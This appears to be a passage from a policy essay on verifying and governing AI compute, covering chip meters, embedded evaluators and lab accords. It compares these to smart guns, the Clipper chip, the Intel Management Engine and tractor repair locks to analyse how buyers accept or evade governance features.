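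The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, comes closer to the purpose of metering. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The request covers both technical tools and rules, so it could include meters, but signing the statement doesn't oblige anyone to install them. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work on such tools. Anthropic also supported the statement, and thezvi lists Amodei among the signatories.

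Amodei's proposal in September relied on people instead of chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in making promises verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated training and safety practices, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to adopt such evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't endorse a specific policy.

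An evaluator inside the company could check some of what a meter would measure. AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that developers might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would leave 5,000 for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the split. A simple on-chip counter couldn't do this, because it can't distinguish customers' use of a model from employees' use. But an evaluator who reads the company's usage logs has to trust that nobody has altered them or left out a cluster. The two methods would work better together, with the chips providing signed totals and the evaluator finding out what the computing was for.

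On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could comply without producing comparable records. None of the four layers is a meter in the chips, and the July statement and September pledges don't include one either.

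### Limits proposed since October

Amodei and OpenAI each published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei's five principles for a law are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on using AI to improve AI, and limits that tie the pace of development to progress on safety. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

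None of the five principles requires chip-level metering, but a regulator would need some way to enforce the speed limits. Anthropic's own delay shows why this is difficult. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and, according to UA.News, continued smaller research projects in the meantime. Those projects might keep the cluster busy throughout the pause, so a counter that measured only how long chips ran might not reveal the delay. To prove to OpenAI that no large run had started, Anthropic would need a meter that showed how many chips were working together, or an evaluator OpenAI trusted.

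OpenAI proposes to limit how far AI surpasses people, and to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text. It has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports criticism that outsiders can't verify those figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code, and that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance. Perplexity is a measure of the finished model, not of the computing used to train it, which is what a chip meter records. A company that found a more efficient training method could improve its model's perplexity without using more computing, so neither measure could replace the other.

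According to thezvi, Amodei also asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. This means a frontier developer supports a governance feature, but the Act doesn't require metering, and Anthropic could support it without accepting any new check on clusters in the United States.

### Developers that design their own chips

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium. A developer with its own design doesn't need a chipmaker's permission to leave out a governance feature. If Nvidia made metering a condition of sale, Google could move sensitive work to TPUs, provided it had enough of them and had adapted its software. Switching would be much easier for Google than for a developer that depended on Nvidia.

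Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half of its own design, and only the Nvidia chips have meters. The meters cover 50% of its compute, but they would record nothing of a forbidden run on its own chips. A rival that uses only Nvidia chips would have meters on every run. This rival would be the developer that accepted alone in the payoff table, with a payoff of −4, so it would have good reason to oppose the rule. A law could avoid this problem by applying to every chip above a set performance level, whoever designed it.

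A company that designs its own chips could also adopt metering sooner, without persuading Nvidia. The security circuits needn't take up much of the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with 10,000 small security blocks, each of fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design uses a separate processor, inside a tamper-proof case, to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. That would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

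Rivals would have less reason to trust such a meter, though, because the company it measured would have designed the chip and would probably hold the key that signs its firmware. Outside engineers could inspect the design, and Ansari notes that the second proposal recommends open-source security components, which would make inspection easier. Regulators would also need to know how many chips existed, in case the developer kept some without meters, and they could ask the manufacturer for the count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, above all TSMC, so a developer can design its own chips and still depend on a manufacturer that knows how many it has made.

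Anthropic rents chips from Google, a competitor that already has billing records of how much computing Anthropic does on them. A meter that reported the same total to a regulator would reveal little more to Google, but it might give OpenAI and other rivals a new reason to worry about leaks. If Google's own training stayed unmetered, Anthropic would still know much less about Google's runs than Google knew about Anthropic's.

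## Smart guns and the buyers who refused them

Few buyers have had to choose between an AI chip with a governance feature and one without, but American gun owners have faced a similar choice. A smart gun, also called a personalised gun, fires only for an authorised user. Companies have been trying to sell smart guns in the United States since the 1990s, and lawful gun owners have led the opposition.

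*Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun* (Luke C., 2026) describes a current model with a fingerprint sensor in the grip and a face sensor at the back. The gun unlocks when either sensor recognises the user and locks again as soon as it leaves the user's hand. Other designs use a PIN or a short-range radio tag in a ring or watch.

NSSF (2025), the firearms industry's trade group, dates the idea of smart guns to the mid-1990s, when criminals were wrestling guns from police officers and shooting the officers. Supporters also hope to prevent accidental shootings by children, suicides by teenagers using someone else's gun, and crimes with stolen guns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016). The owner decides who can fire the gun, and the lock needn't send information to anyone else, so in this respect it is less intrusive than any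 of the features proposed for AI chips.

### A ban that one sale could start

In 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to make voluntary reforms, including work on a smart gun. Gun owners boycotted the company. The backlash almost put it out of business, according to Morning Consult's *Smart Guns Have Been Under Development for Decades* (2022). The smart gun was only one of the reforms, so the boycott doesn't show how much customers disliked the gun itself.

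A 2002 New Jersey law made smart guns much more threatening to people who didn't want one. Thirty months after a smart gun went on sale anywhere in the United States, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling any other kind of handgun.

A dealer in Rockville, Maryland, received death threats after he decided in 2014 to stock the Armatix iP1, a German smart gun, according to The Trace (2016), a news site that covers gun violence. Other retailers also dropped plans to sell it. Critics also thought the gun was too expensive and its .22 calibre too small for self-defence, according to The Trace's *Gun owners support smart guns but few would buy them*. Hackers defeated its lock with $15 worth of magnets.

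The New Jersey law gave people a reason to stop others from buying the gun. Suppose 100,000 handgun buyers a year in New Jersey would each pay $50 to keep ordinary models available. The first sale in Maryland would eventually cost them a combined $5 million a year, even if the buyer was delighted with the gun. The earlier model of chip buyers would leave out this kind of opposition because each buyer in it considers only its own costs.

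Even some supporters of smart guns wanted to repeal the law, which they called a "poison pill". In 2016 Governor Chris Christie vetoed a replacement that would have required dealers to stock at least one smart gun but let them keep selling other handguns. New Jersey replaced the law in July 2019 with *NJ S101* (New Jersey Legislature, 2019), which sets up a seven-member commission to write performance standards and keep a roster of approved smart guns. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), every dealer must stock an approved model, display it conspicuously and put up a sign about its features within 60 days of the first gun joining the roster.

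The commission approved its standards in June 2023. According to its web page, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, the commission is still creating the process for listing a gun.

### The guns on sale now

Biofire, a Colorado start-up, began taking pre-orders for its smart gun in April 2023 and announced its first deliveries in August 2024, according to The Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Mammoth Times reports that the gun and its charging dock cost $1,499 and that the company's chief executive claimed "thousands" of pre-orders. Maryland approved the gun in December 2024, and it was the only smart gun on sale there when the Maryland Handgun Roster Board published its *2025 MD HRB Annual Report on Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025). The board adds that three large manufacturers,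 Colt, Remington and FN, had said they were working on smart guns but seem to have stopped, for reasons it doesn't know.

A second company, Lodestar, launched a fingerprint-and-PIN pistol in 2026 for $979.99. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* says there is no reliable public count of smart-gun sales. It cites a market research estimate of $87.8 million for 2024 but advises caution. The caution seems right, because $87.8 million would buy more than 58,000 guns at Biofire's price, and Biofire delivered none until August of that year. For comparison, 1% of the 8.1 million handguns that reached the American market in 2023 is about 81,000.

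### Why the surveys disagree

The NSSF reports in *America's Love of Technology Meets Firearms in an Imperfect Union* (2013) that only 14% of respondents to a poll it commissioned in October 2013 said they were likely to buy a smart gun. In 2016, Julia Wolfson, then at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues published a survey in which 59% of respondents were willing to buy one. In 2019, Cassandra Crifasi, also at Johns Hopkins, and her colleagues found that 19% of gun owners were likely to buy one.

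| Survey | Who answered | Question | Extra price mentioned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSSF, 2013 | 1,200 adults, by phone | How likely they were to buy a gun with "smart gun technology" | None in this question | 14% likely, 74% unlikely |
| Wolfson, 2016 | 3,949 adults, online | If buying a new handgun, how willing they would be to choose a "childproof" one | None | 59% willing (43% of gun owners) |
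| Crifasi, 2019 | About 1,500 gun owners, online | How likely they were to buy a smart gun at a higher price | $300 | 19% likely |

The first two surveys probably got different results largely because they asked different questions. Wolfson asked people to imagine they were already buying a handgun. The NSSF did not, so someone who would never buy any gun would naturally answer "unlikely".

In *Smart Guns, Dumb Survey* (2016), the NSSF, a trade group, objects to the word "childproof", reasonably, since it promises the result that buyers doubt. But in its own poll, the NSSF told people that the guns would rely on battery power. If the question about buying came after that, the description may have made some of them less willing to buy. The NSSF also argues that people who answer online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because Crifasi's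 survey was online too.

Crifasi's 19% is best compared with the 43% of gun owners in Wolfson's survey. The $300 is an obvious reason for the lower figure, though the surveys also used different wording. According to NSSF (2019), only 5% of Crifasi's respondents were very likely to buy.

Later polls look more favorable. Morning Consult found in 2022 that 55% of gun owners would be comfortable using a smart gun, and Gizmodo's *Firearm enthusiasts are warming up to smart guns* (2022) suggested that falling prices might explain the apparent change since Crifasi's survey. But gun owners could be comfortable using a smart gun without being willing to pay an extra $300 for it, so opinion may not have changed at all.

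None of these surveys measures aversion cost. A gun owner who won't pay $300 for a lock might accept it for free. Measuring aversion cost would require asking owners how much cheaper a smart gun would have to be before they chose it over an ordinary one. The closest figure is probably the 24% of gun owners in Wolfson's survey who were unwilling to buy a smart gun even though the question mentioned no extra cost.

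### Reasons for refusing

Many owners worry that the gun won't fire when they need it. In Crifasi's survey 70% had concerns about reliability, and in the NSSF's poll 84% of gun owners thought smart guns would be unreliable. Crifasi told Marketplace's *Gun owners want smart guns on the market* (2019) that most people used to own guns for hunting but now own them for self-defence. A failure is more serious in self-defence than in hunting, because someone facing an intruder could die.

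Manufacturers have done little to calm this fear. A Biofire prototype twice failed to fire in a demonstration for Reuters, according to Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*. The company's founder blamed prototype mechanical parts and said the electronics worked. Biofire also took pre-orders before publishing failure rates, though it promised to release the rates before customers made their final payments.

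The risk of failure matters more for some uses of a gun than for others. The NSSF said in 2013 that police wouldn't trust their lives to a battery-powered chip. But Police1's *RFID firearms* reports that a Texas sheriff's office now uses guns with a radio-tag lock when it moves prisoners. A deputy sitting near a prisoner has more reason than most people to fear that someone will grab the gun. The manufacturer calls this one of the first known uses by an American police agency, so it doesn't show that police in general have changed their minds.

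Cost is the next most common objection, and more than half of Crifasi's respondents raised it. There is less evidence about distrust of tracking. Lodestar advertises that its gun needs no cloud connection and that nobody can disable it remotely, so it evidently expects customers to ask. Readers of Emily Post News' *Smart Gun CEO* asked Biofire's chief executive about privacy. But the main surveys give no figure for how many owners would refuse a smart gun for this reason.

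The NRA mainly feared a mandate. NRA-ILA's *Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of So-called Smart Guns* (2013) warned that smart guns could lead to a ban on every gun without the technology. This fear was reasonable, since New Jersey had already passed such a ban. In the NSSF's poll, 70% of adults opposed a mandate and 17% supported one.

### The feature and the mandate

Crifasi's survey helps to separate dislike of smart guns from dislike of the mandate. In it, 79% of gun owners supported letting dealers stock smart guns alongside ordinary ones, although only 19% were likely to pay the extra $300 for one. Most owners therefore did not object to the sale of smart guns, as long as they could still buy ordinary ones. The New Jersey law threatened to take that choice away, which helps explain why some people tried to stop a dealer in another state from selling the iP1.

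If the mandate had also been the main reason for weak sales, sales should have risen strongly after New Jersey repealed it. There is no sign that they have, although the first Biofire guns reached customers only in 2024. Concerns about price and reliability seem to explain the weak sales better. Biometric Update mentions resistance to Biofire from gun-rights groups, but no threats against dealers like those in 2014. This fits the idea that the mandate caused the anger, but the reaction may also have been milder because Biofire's gun was more powerful than the iP1 and arrived when most people were used to unlocking a phone with a fingerprint.

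The repeal did not end the fear of a mandate either. Biometric Update's *US first biometric gun to reach buyers this month* notes that then-President Joe Biden had previously argued for biometric safety measures on every gun sold. Lodestar's chief executive told Morning Consult that he opposed any regulation of smart guns because it risked "a tremendous amount of resistance", but he was more open to a rebate for buyers.

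The Commerce Department could recommend looser export limits for chips with governance features, which would be a similar reward. The Chip Security Act has no trigger like New Jersey's, but it requires a later assessment of stronger mechanisms. A chipmaker that shows a licensing system working might therefore make a licensing mandate more likely, so chipmakers could decide not to develop such features. Nvidia still introduced Fleet Intelligence while Congress was considering a tracking law.

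### Which owners were the risky ones

The people who refused smart guns were mostly lawful owners with no crime to hide. Criminals have little reason to fear the lock, because Lodestar's gun accepts up to 50 fingerprints, and someone who buys it for a person barred from owning guns can add that person's finger. The lock can stop a thief or a child, but not an owner who wants to pass the gun on. A chip buyer who plans to evade the rules has a much stronger reason to refuse a location check, because the check threatens that plan.

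Lawful owners showed some adverse selection, however. Crifasi found that owners who stored their guns safely were 50% more likely to be interested in buying a smart gun. Suppose half of owners store their guns safely and 22.5% of them buy one, compared with 15% of careless owners. Smart guns would then be in about 19% of homes with guns. If careless homes accounted for 90% of the danger, smart guns would cover about 16% of it. That gap is small compared with the one in the invented chip market, where governed chips covered 98% of computing power but only 20% of the risk.

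The actual benefit could be smaller still, because a careful owner might stop using a safe after buying a smart gun. The NSSF warns of this false sense of security. It has an interest in criticising the technology, but the same warning would apply to a regulator that stopped inspecting data centres because their chips answered pings.

### How guns differ from chips

A gun owner who refuses a smart gun gives up almost nothing, because ordinary handguns are legal, familiar and usually cheaper. Even a slight dislike of the lock is enough to lose the sale, so we can't tell from weak sales how strong the dislike was. A bank that gives up Nvidia's chips has to accept worse chips or rewrite its software, so it might tolerate a feature it dislikes much more than gun owners dislike the lock.

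The fear of failure is most relevant to offline licences and says little about location checks, which can't stop a chip.

Guns also stay useful much longer than AI chips stay competitive. Americans owned 192 million guns in 1994, including 65 million handguns, according to the Office of Justice Programs, and a well-kept gun from that year still works. If every new handgun had a lock, locked handguns would take eight years at the 2023 rate of supply to match the number of handguns Americans already owned in 1994. A mandate for AI chips could cover most computing power much sooner. If the world's total doubled every year and all new chips were governed, the old chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. That eighth could still be dangerous if buyers seeking to evade the rules had collected much of it.

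## The Clipper chip and the Intel Management Engine

Gun owners could easily refuse a smart gun because ordinary guns stayed on sale. Two cases from computing show how much such alternatives matter. In 1993 the US government offered the public an encryption chip called Clipper while keeping a way to obtain the keys, and hardly anyone bought it. Since 2006 Intel has built a separate processor, the Management Engine, into its computers, and hundreds of millions of people have bought them. Critics of both objected that someone other than the owner might control the hardware.

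### How key escrow worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a small box that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping agency, designed a different chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead.

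The new chip, Clipper, relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government kept that key in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a locked copy of the temporary key. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call without a valid block.
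3. Police with a court order recorded the call and the block, and used a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number.
4. They showed the order to the two agencies, which released their halves of the chip's key. With the whole key, the police could unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.

Splitting the Clipper key between two agencies protected callers, because either agency could block decryption by withholding its half. Requiring two signatures on an AI chip's offline licence would instead make a shutdown easier, because either signer could cause one by refusing to sign.

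### A voluntary scheme

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the Clipper programme voluntary, and nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone. The statement said that the administration was neither banning other encryption nor saying that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

The government tried other ways to make Clipper the standard. It promised to buy several thousand devices, and in February 1994 it adopted a federal standard that let agencies require key escrow in the telecommunications equipment they bought (NIST 1994). Companies also needed a licence to export strong encryption, which the law treated as a munition, and the government hinted that products with Clipper would get one more easily.

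The public response was hostile. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, report that only two of the 320 comments NIST received were positive. Some companies feared that a ban on other encryption would come next.

There was some reason to fear that the government would ban unescrowed encryption. In January 1992 Brent Scowcroft, then the national security adviser, wrote that a planned wiretapping law would give officials "a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix". In September 1994 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, said he would ask Congress for a ban if his agents ran into unescrowed encryption. The White House disowned the remark, and no ban followed. Congress passed the wiretapping law that year, but as Kehl and colleagues point out, it exempted telephone companies from decrypting calls that customers had encrypted themselves.

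A buyer who sees a location check on an AI chip as the first step towards licensing is making the same kind of guess. In the 1990s, people who made that guess were right about what some officials wanted, but the officials were unable to get it.

### Would criminals use it?

Opponents of Clipper argued that it would suffer from adverse selection, though they didn't use the term. At a hearing in 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal or terrorist group would choose the one code to which the US government held the keys. There were plenty of other codes, including PGP, a free program that the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991 and that soon spread abroad. While federal prosecutors investigated him for exporting a munition, MIT Press published the program's code as a 600-page book and sold it around the world. The prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

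Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, answered this objection in Wired magazine. According to an archive of predictions at Elon University, he wrote that criminals would have to build their own systems, which wouldn't work with the devices most other people used. NIST added that if escrow succeeded, unescrowed encryption would become harder to find. In terms of the earlier model, lawful buyers who accepted Clipper would make it harder for everyone else to avoid the chip.

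Baker's argument works for a criminal who wants to make an encrypted call to a bank, but it is weak for criminals who want to talk to each other. A gang of ten would need only ten matching telephones without escrow to encrypt all calls among its members, even if every other household in the country had Clipper.

AI chips are more like the gang's telephones than the bank's, because a developer's chips have to work with one another but not with any other company's. A hidden cluster of old Nvidia chips would run the same software as a governed cluster. Baker's reasoning applies mainly to a buyer who has to switch to another make, such as Huawei, and loses the software that most developers write for Nvidia.

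In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while defeating the government's access. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that no other technology did the same job. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites Blaze's finding as a warning against the Chip Security Act.

A criminal who knew about the flaw could have bought a Clipper telephone for its good encryption and still been counted as covered by the escrow system. Similarly, a smuggler who expects to fool a chip's location check could buy the chip and be counted as covered by the check.

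### Who bought Clipper telephones

AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip. A government briefing from February 1993, published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), described a plan for AT&T to make 9,000 units for the government at about $1,000 each, half what the FBI usually paid for a secure telephone.

By the autumn of 1995 AT&T had sold about 17,000 encryption boxes of all models. The FBI had bought 9,000 with Clipper, hoping to get the market started. Most of the others had weaker encryption that AT&T was allowed to export, and went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries.

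About 53% of the boxes had escrowed keys, but the FBI owned nearly all of those and had no need to wiretap its own phones, so escrow probably covered almost none of the risk. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* adds that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. A regulator who counted AI chips in government data centres towards a coverage target could similarly overestimate how much of the risk it had covered.

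A system with so few users also costs a lot per user. Officials expected the two escrow agencies to cost $16 million a year to run. Divided among 9,000 telephones, the full $16 million would have been about $1,800 per telephone each year, more than the price of the telephone.

The sales figures don't show how much buyers disliked escrow, because Clipper telephones had other drawbacks. Each cost over $1,000 and was useless unless the other person had one too. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper even if people had trusted the government, because Clipper needed a special chip while software could increasingly encrypt for almost nothing. Selling AT&T's original model, which had no escrow, alongside the new one would have been a good test, but AT&T recalled the original.

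The foreign customers who bought weak encryption without escrow may not have had the option of strong encryption with it, so their purchases are limited evidence that buyers avoid escrow. In 1993 the White House expected to license Clipper exports for American companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad.

### Why the government gave up

After Clipper failed, the government rewarded companies that promised to add a form of escrow to their products. For two years from January 1997, these companies could export somewhat stronger encryption. The Chip Security Act could lead to a similar reward.

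The reward wasn't enough. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that escrow would slow the American technology sector's growth abroad. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 study that forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years from encryption export controls in general. That forecast doesn't show how many customers escrow would have driven away.

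The warning about encryption was still more believable than the ones trade groups now give about AI chips, because foreign customers could buy elsewhere. German companies were already selling strong encryption that American rivals couldn't export. In September 1999 the US government removed almost all export limits on retail encryption.

The criminals who stayed outside the scheme did less damage than officials had feared, at least for a while. Blaze reports that police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in the latest yearly figures he had, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They often found another way in, such as through the computer at one end of the conversation. The figures exclude wiretaps that police never attempted because they expected encryption, and they predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps. Still, the harm from an ungoverned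 product depends partly on what other methods investigators have. For smuggled chips, these include customs records and informants.

### A processor that came with the computer

The Intel Management Engine is a small computer inside the chipset, the set of circuits that connects the main processor to the rest of the machine. Companies use one of its functions to repair and update employees' computers remotely. Because nearly all traffic between the main processor and outside devices passes through the chipset, the engine has access to almost all the data on the computer, according to *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode (Positive Technologies)*.

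The Intel Management Engine is a general management tool that Intel did not build to enforce any government's rules, but it worries people for some of the same reasons as an AI chip with a remote lock. A project description quoted by Security Affairs says the engine has been in every Intel board since 2006, has full access to the network and memory, and keeps running even if the owner switches it off in the computer's settings.

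Owners can't simply delete the Intel Management Engine, because it helps start the computer and a machine without it may not work. It also accepts only firmware that Intel has signed, so owners can't write a harmless replacement.

In August 2017 researchers Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies announced that they had found an undocumented setting that turns the Management Engine off once the computer has started. The setting's name refers to the High Assurance Platform, which The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) describes as a security framework developed by the NSA.

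Intel confirmed the discovery. In a statement carried by Help Net Security's *Researchers figured out how to disable the Intel ME controller* (2017), it said computer makers had asked for the change because one of their customers was evaluating the government programme. Intel had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

The setting may not turn the engine off completely. Pearson (2017), in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, objected that it limits the engine without disabling it, and that attackers could still exploit what remains. He added that the equivalent processor in AMD's computers can't be removed either. A buyer who disliked Intel's engine therefore couldn't avoid the problem by switching to Intel's main competitor.

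### Exemptions for some buyers

In the earlier model, a buyer either accepts the feature or leaves. The customer that prompted Intel's setting instead got the same processor with most of the Management Engine switched off.

Large buyers are in the best position to ask for an exemption from a governance feature. Suppose a version of an AI chip without the feature would cost Nvidia $5 million to design and test, and Nvidia earns $20,000 on each chip. The exemption pays for itself if it saves more than 250 chip sales. A cloud company that orders 10,000 chips can ask for one, but a hospital that orders 50 probably can't, even if it dislikes the feature more.

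Some ordinary customers could also buy computers without a working engine. In late 2017 Purism and System76, two small American makers of Linux computers, began disabling it on their laptops. Dell listed some business laptops with the engine "inoperable" for about $21 extra. It then told reporters that the option had appeared on its public website by mistake and was meant for selected customers who required it.

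The $21 surcharge is 1.5% of the price of a $1,400 laptop. Anyone who paid it had an aversion cost of at least $21, but some might have been willing to pay ten times more. The surcharge also doesn't measure aversion among people who had never heard of the Management Engine, who were probably most of Dell's customers.

The Chip Security Act's exemptions, such as the one for chips inside the United States, mostly favour American companies, which have the most influence in Washington. Most of these companies are low-risk, so exempting them needn't do much harm. If ten ordinary units in the invented market were exempt, coverage of risk would fall only from 100% to 98%. But if one of the two evasion-minded units also got an exempt chip, perhaps through a front company in California, coverage would fall to about 58%.

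An exemption can also spread if its details become public. Intel put its setting into everybody's hardware, so once the researchers had published it, people Intel had never meant to exempt could use it. A chipmaker could reduce this risk by signing a separate permission for each exempt chip, so that no permission would work on another chip.

Buyers who don't get an exemption may become suspicious because others did. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, called for an official review of Intel's products. It described the engine as a back door, and complained that the NSA could use the hidden setting to protect its own computers while everyone else's stayed exposed. The setting doesn't prove that American agencies ever used the engine to spy, since a careful agency would want it off to give hackers less to attack. But the association couldn't have made this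 complaint if the US government had used the same machines as everyone else. Nine months later, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20.

### Which case AI chips resemble

For most lawful buyers outside China, the AI chip market looks more like Intel's market than the Clipper chip's. If location checks were mandatory, a bank in Frankfurt that disliked them would have about as little choice as one that disliked the Management Engine.

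The comparison with Intel's engine may make buyers look more tolerant than they are. Most people accepted the engine without knowing it existed, whereas buyers of AI chips have engineers who study the hardware, and Congress is debating location checks in public. The engine also hasn't shut down its owners' computers over a political dispute, so its success is poor evidence that a foreign ministry would accept an offline licence. Clipper is a better guide to how foreign governments would react, because a government held the keys. The United States lobbied its allies to adopt key escrow, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, left it out of its 1997 encryption guidelines.

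For buyers who want to evade controls, the market looks more like the Clipper chip's, because an old or smuggled Nvidia chip does the same work as a governed one. But these chips are harder to get than PGP, which anyone could copy for free or type in from a book. Nobody can copy an H200, and smuggled ones are expensive.

Huawei could change this for lawful buyers as well. If it began exporting large numbers of chips nearly as good as Nvidia's, a ministry in Jakarta would be in much the same position as a foreign customer for encryption in 1997, who could buy from a German company and keep the keys.

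## Old tractors and the measurement of what buyers pay to avoid a feature

Since 2020, news reports have described American farmers bidding up decades-old tractors that they can repair without a dealer's software. Tractor prices at auction are public and may help measure what people will pay to avoid a feature. However, some of the premium for old tractors may have nothing to do with software, because tractors changed in several other ways at about the same time as the software arrived.

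### What farmers have paid

The Star Tribune's *For tech-weary Midwest farmers, 40-year-old tractors now a hot commodity* (2020) describes a Minnesota farmer, Kris Folland, who paid $18,000 for a 1979 John Deere 4440 when a new tractor would have cost at least $150,000. He can fix the old tractor without a computer, and he added satellite-guided steering to it.

Old tractors in very good condition cost much more. The table's two 2019 sales come from the same report. The other sales come from Machinery Pete's *John Deere 4440 Sold For Record Price on Iowa Auction Yesterday* (2022), AgWeb's *Big Ticket Tractor* (2025), AgWeb's *Classic Tractor Shines* (2025) and The Drive's *This 18-Year-Old Peterbilt Sold for $280K*.

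| John Deere model | Year built | Hours of use | Auction price | Date of sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4440 | 1980 | 2,147 | $43,500 | April 2019 |
| 4640 | 1979 | 826 | $61,000 | August 2019 |
| 4440 | 1982 | 2,747 | $72,000 | November 2022 |
| 8210 | 2001 | 3,059 | $132,500 | March 2025 |
| 4455 | 1989 | 3,066 | $80,750 | September 2025 |
| 8210 | 2000 | 3,692 | $133,250 | December 2025 |

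These are exceptional machines, since tractors like the 4440 typically last 12,000 to 15,000 hours. The average 4440 sold for $26,754 in 2022. The average price of a 4455 rose from just under $37,850 to $44,751 in the five years to 2025. That increase of about 18% was less than general inflation. A typical old tractor has therefore held its value well for its age, but its price hasn't risen sharply.

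Old tractors also sold for high prices before 2020. MPR News' *Old farm machinery harvesting high prices* (2013) reports that a John Deere 4450 that cost about $54,000 new in 1988 sold for $70,750 in March 2013. Farming was booming then, whereas Folland bought his tractor in a difficult period for farmers.

### Software locks and the case against Deere

A modern tractor has electronic control units that store a code when they detect a fault and may also cut the engine's power. The owner then needs software to read and clear the code, and sometimes to "pair" a new part with the tractor before the part will work. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Deere makes the only software that can do every electronic repair on its machines, and it used to give that software only to its authorised dealers.

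*'Right-to-repair' fight extends from iPhones to tractors* (Belz, 2020) describes a farmer whose $120,000 tractor showed an error code and cut its engine to half power. He couldn't find out why, so he had to ask the dealership to send someone with a computer. Such visits can cost $150 an hour, and a breakdown at harvest time can cost much more in lost crops.

The FTC sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that it had illegally monopolised repairs. Deere denied this. On 8 July 2026 the FTC, five states and Deere filed a proposed settlement that would require Deere to offer farmers and independent repairers the same tools as its dealers for ten years, on fair and reasonable terms. It will have the force of law only once a judge approves it. The case was still pending in August, but Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime, according to Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere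 repair access*. Mondaq's *Right To Repair* (2026) reports that the same judge has preliminarily approved a separate $99 million settlement with farmers.

Deere's lock resembles an offline licence in one way that matters to buyers, because the owner may need somebody else's help to restart a stopped machine. It isn't a governance feature, though, since it protects a company's repair business and doesn't enforce a rule about how people use tractors.

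### Why a regression can blame the wrong feature

Economists often estimate the value of a product's features with a hedonic regression, which compares the prices of many versions of the product. For tractors it might be

*log P = α + β·Lock + γ₁·Age + γ₂·Hours + γ₃·Power + ε*

Here *P* is the auction price, and *Lock* is 1 if the tractor has a software lock and 0 if it doesn't. The *γ* coefficients measure the effects of age, hours of use and engine power, *α* is a constant, and *ε* covers everything else. If *β* is −0.10, locked tractors sell for about 10% less than unlocked ones of the same age, hours and power.

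In *A hedonic analysis of farm tractor auction prices*, Pearson, Fiechter and Campbell (2026) used a more detailed version on tractors of 300 to 450 horsepower. An extra hour of use lowered the price by about $118 for a tractor with fewer than 500 hours, but by only about $2 for one with more than 10,000. They didn't include a variable for software locks, but they found that Deere tractors sold for about $36,000 more than similar ones from Case IH, a rival make. Deere tractors may also have cost more when new, so the difference doesn't show that farmers like Deere's locks.

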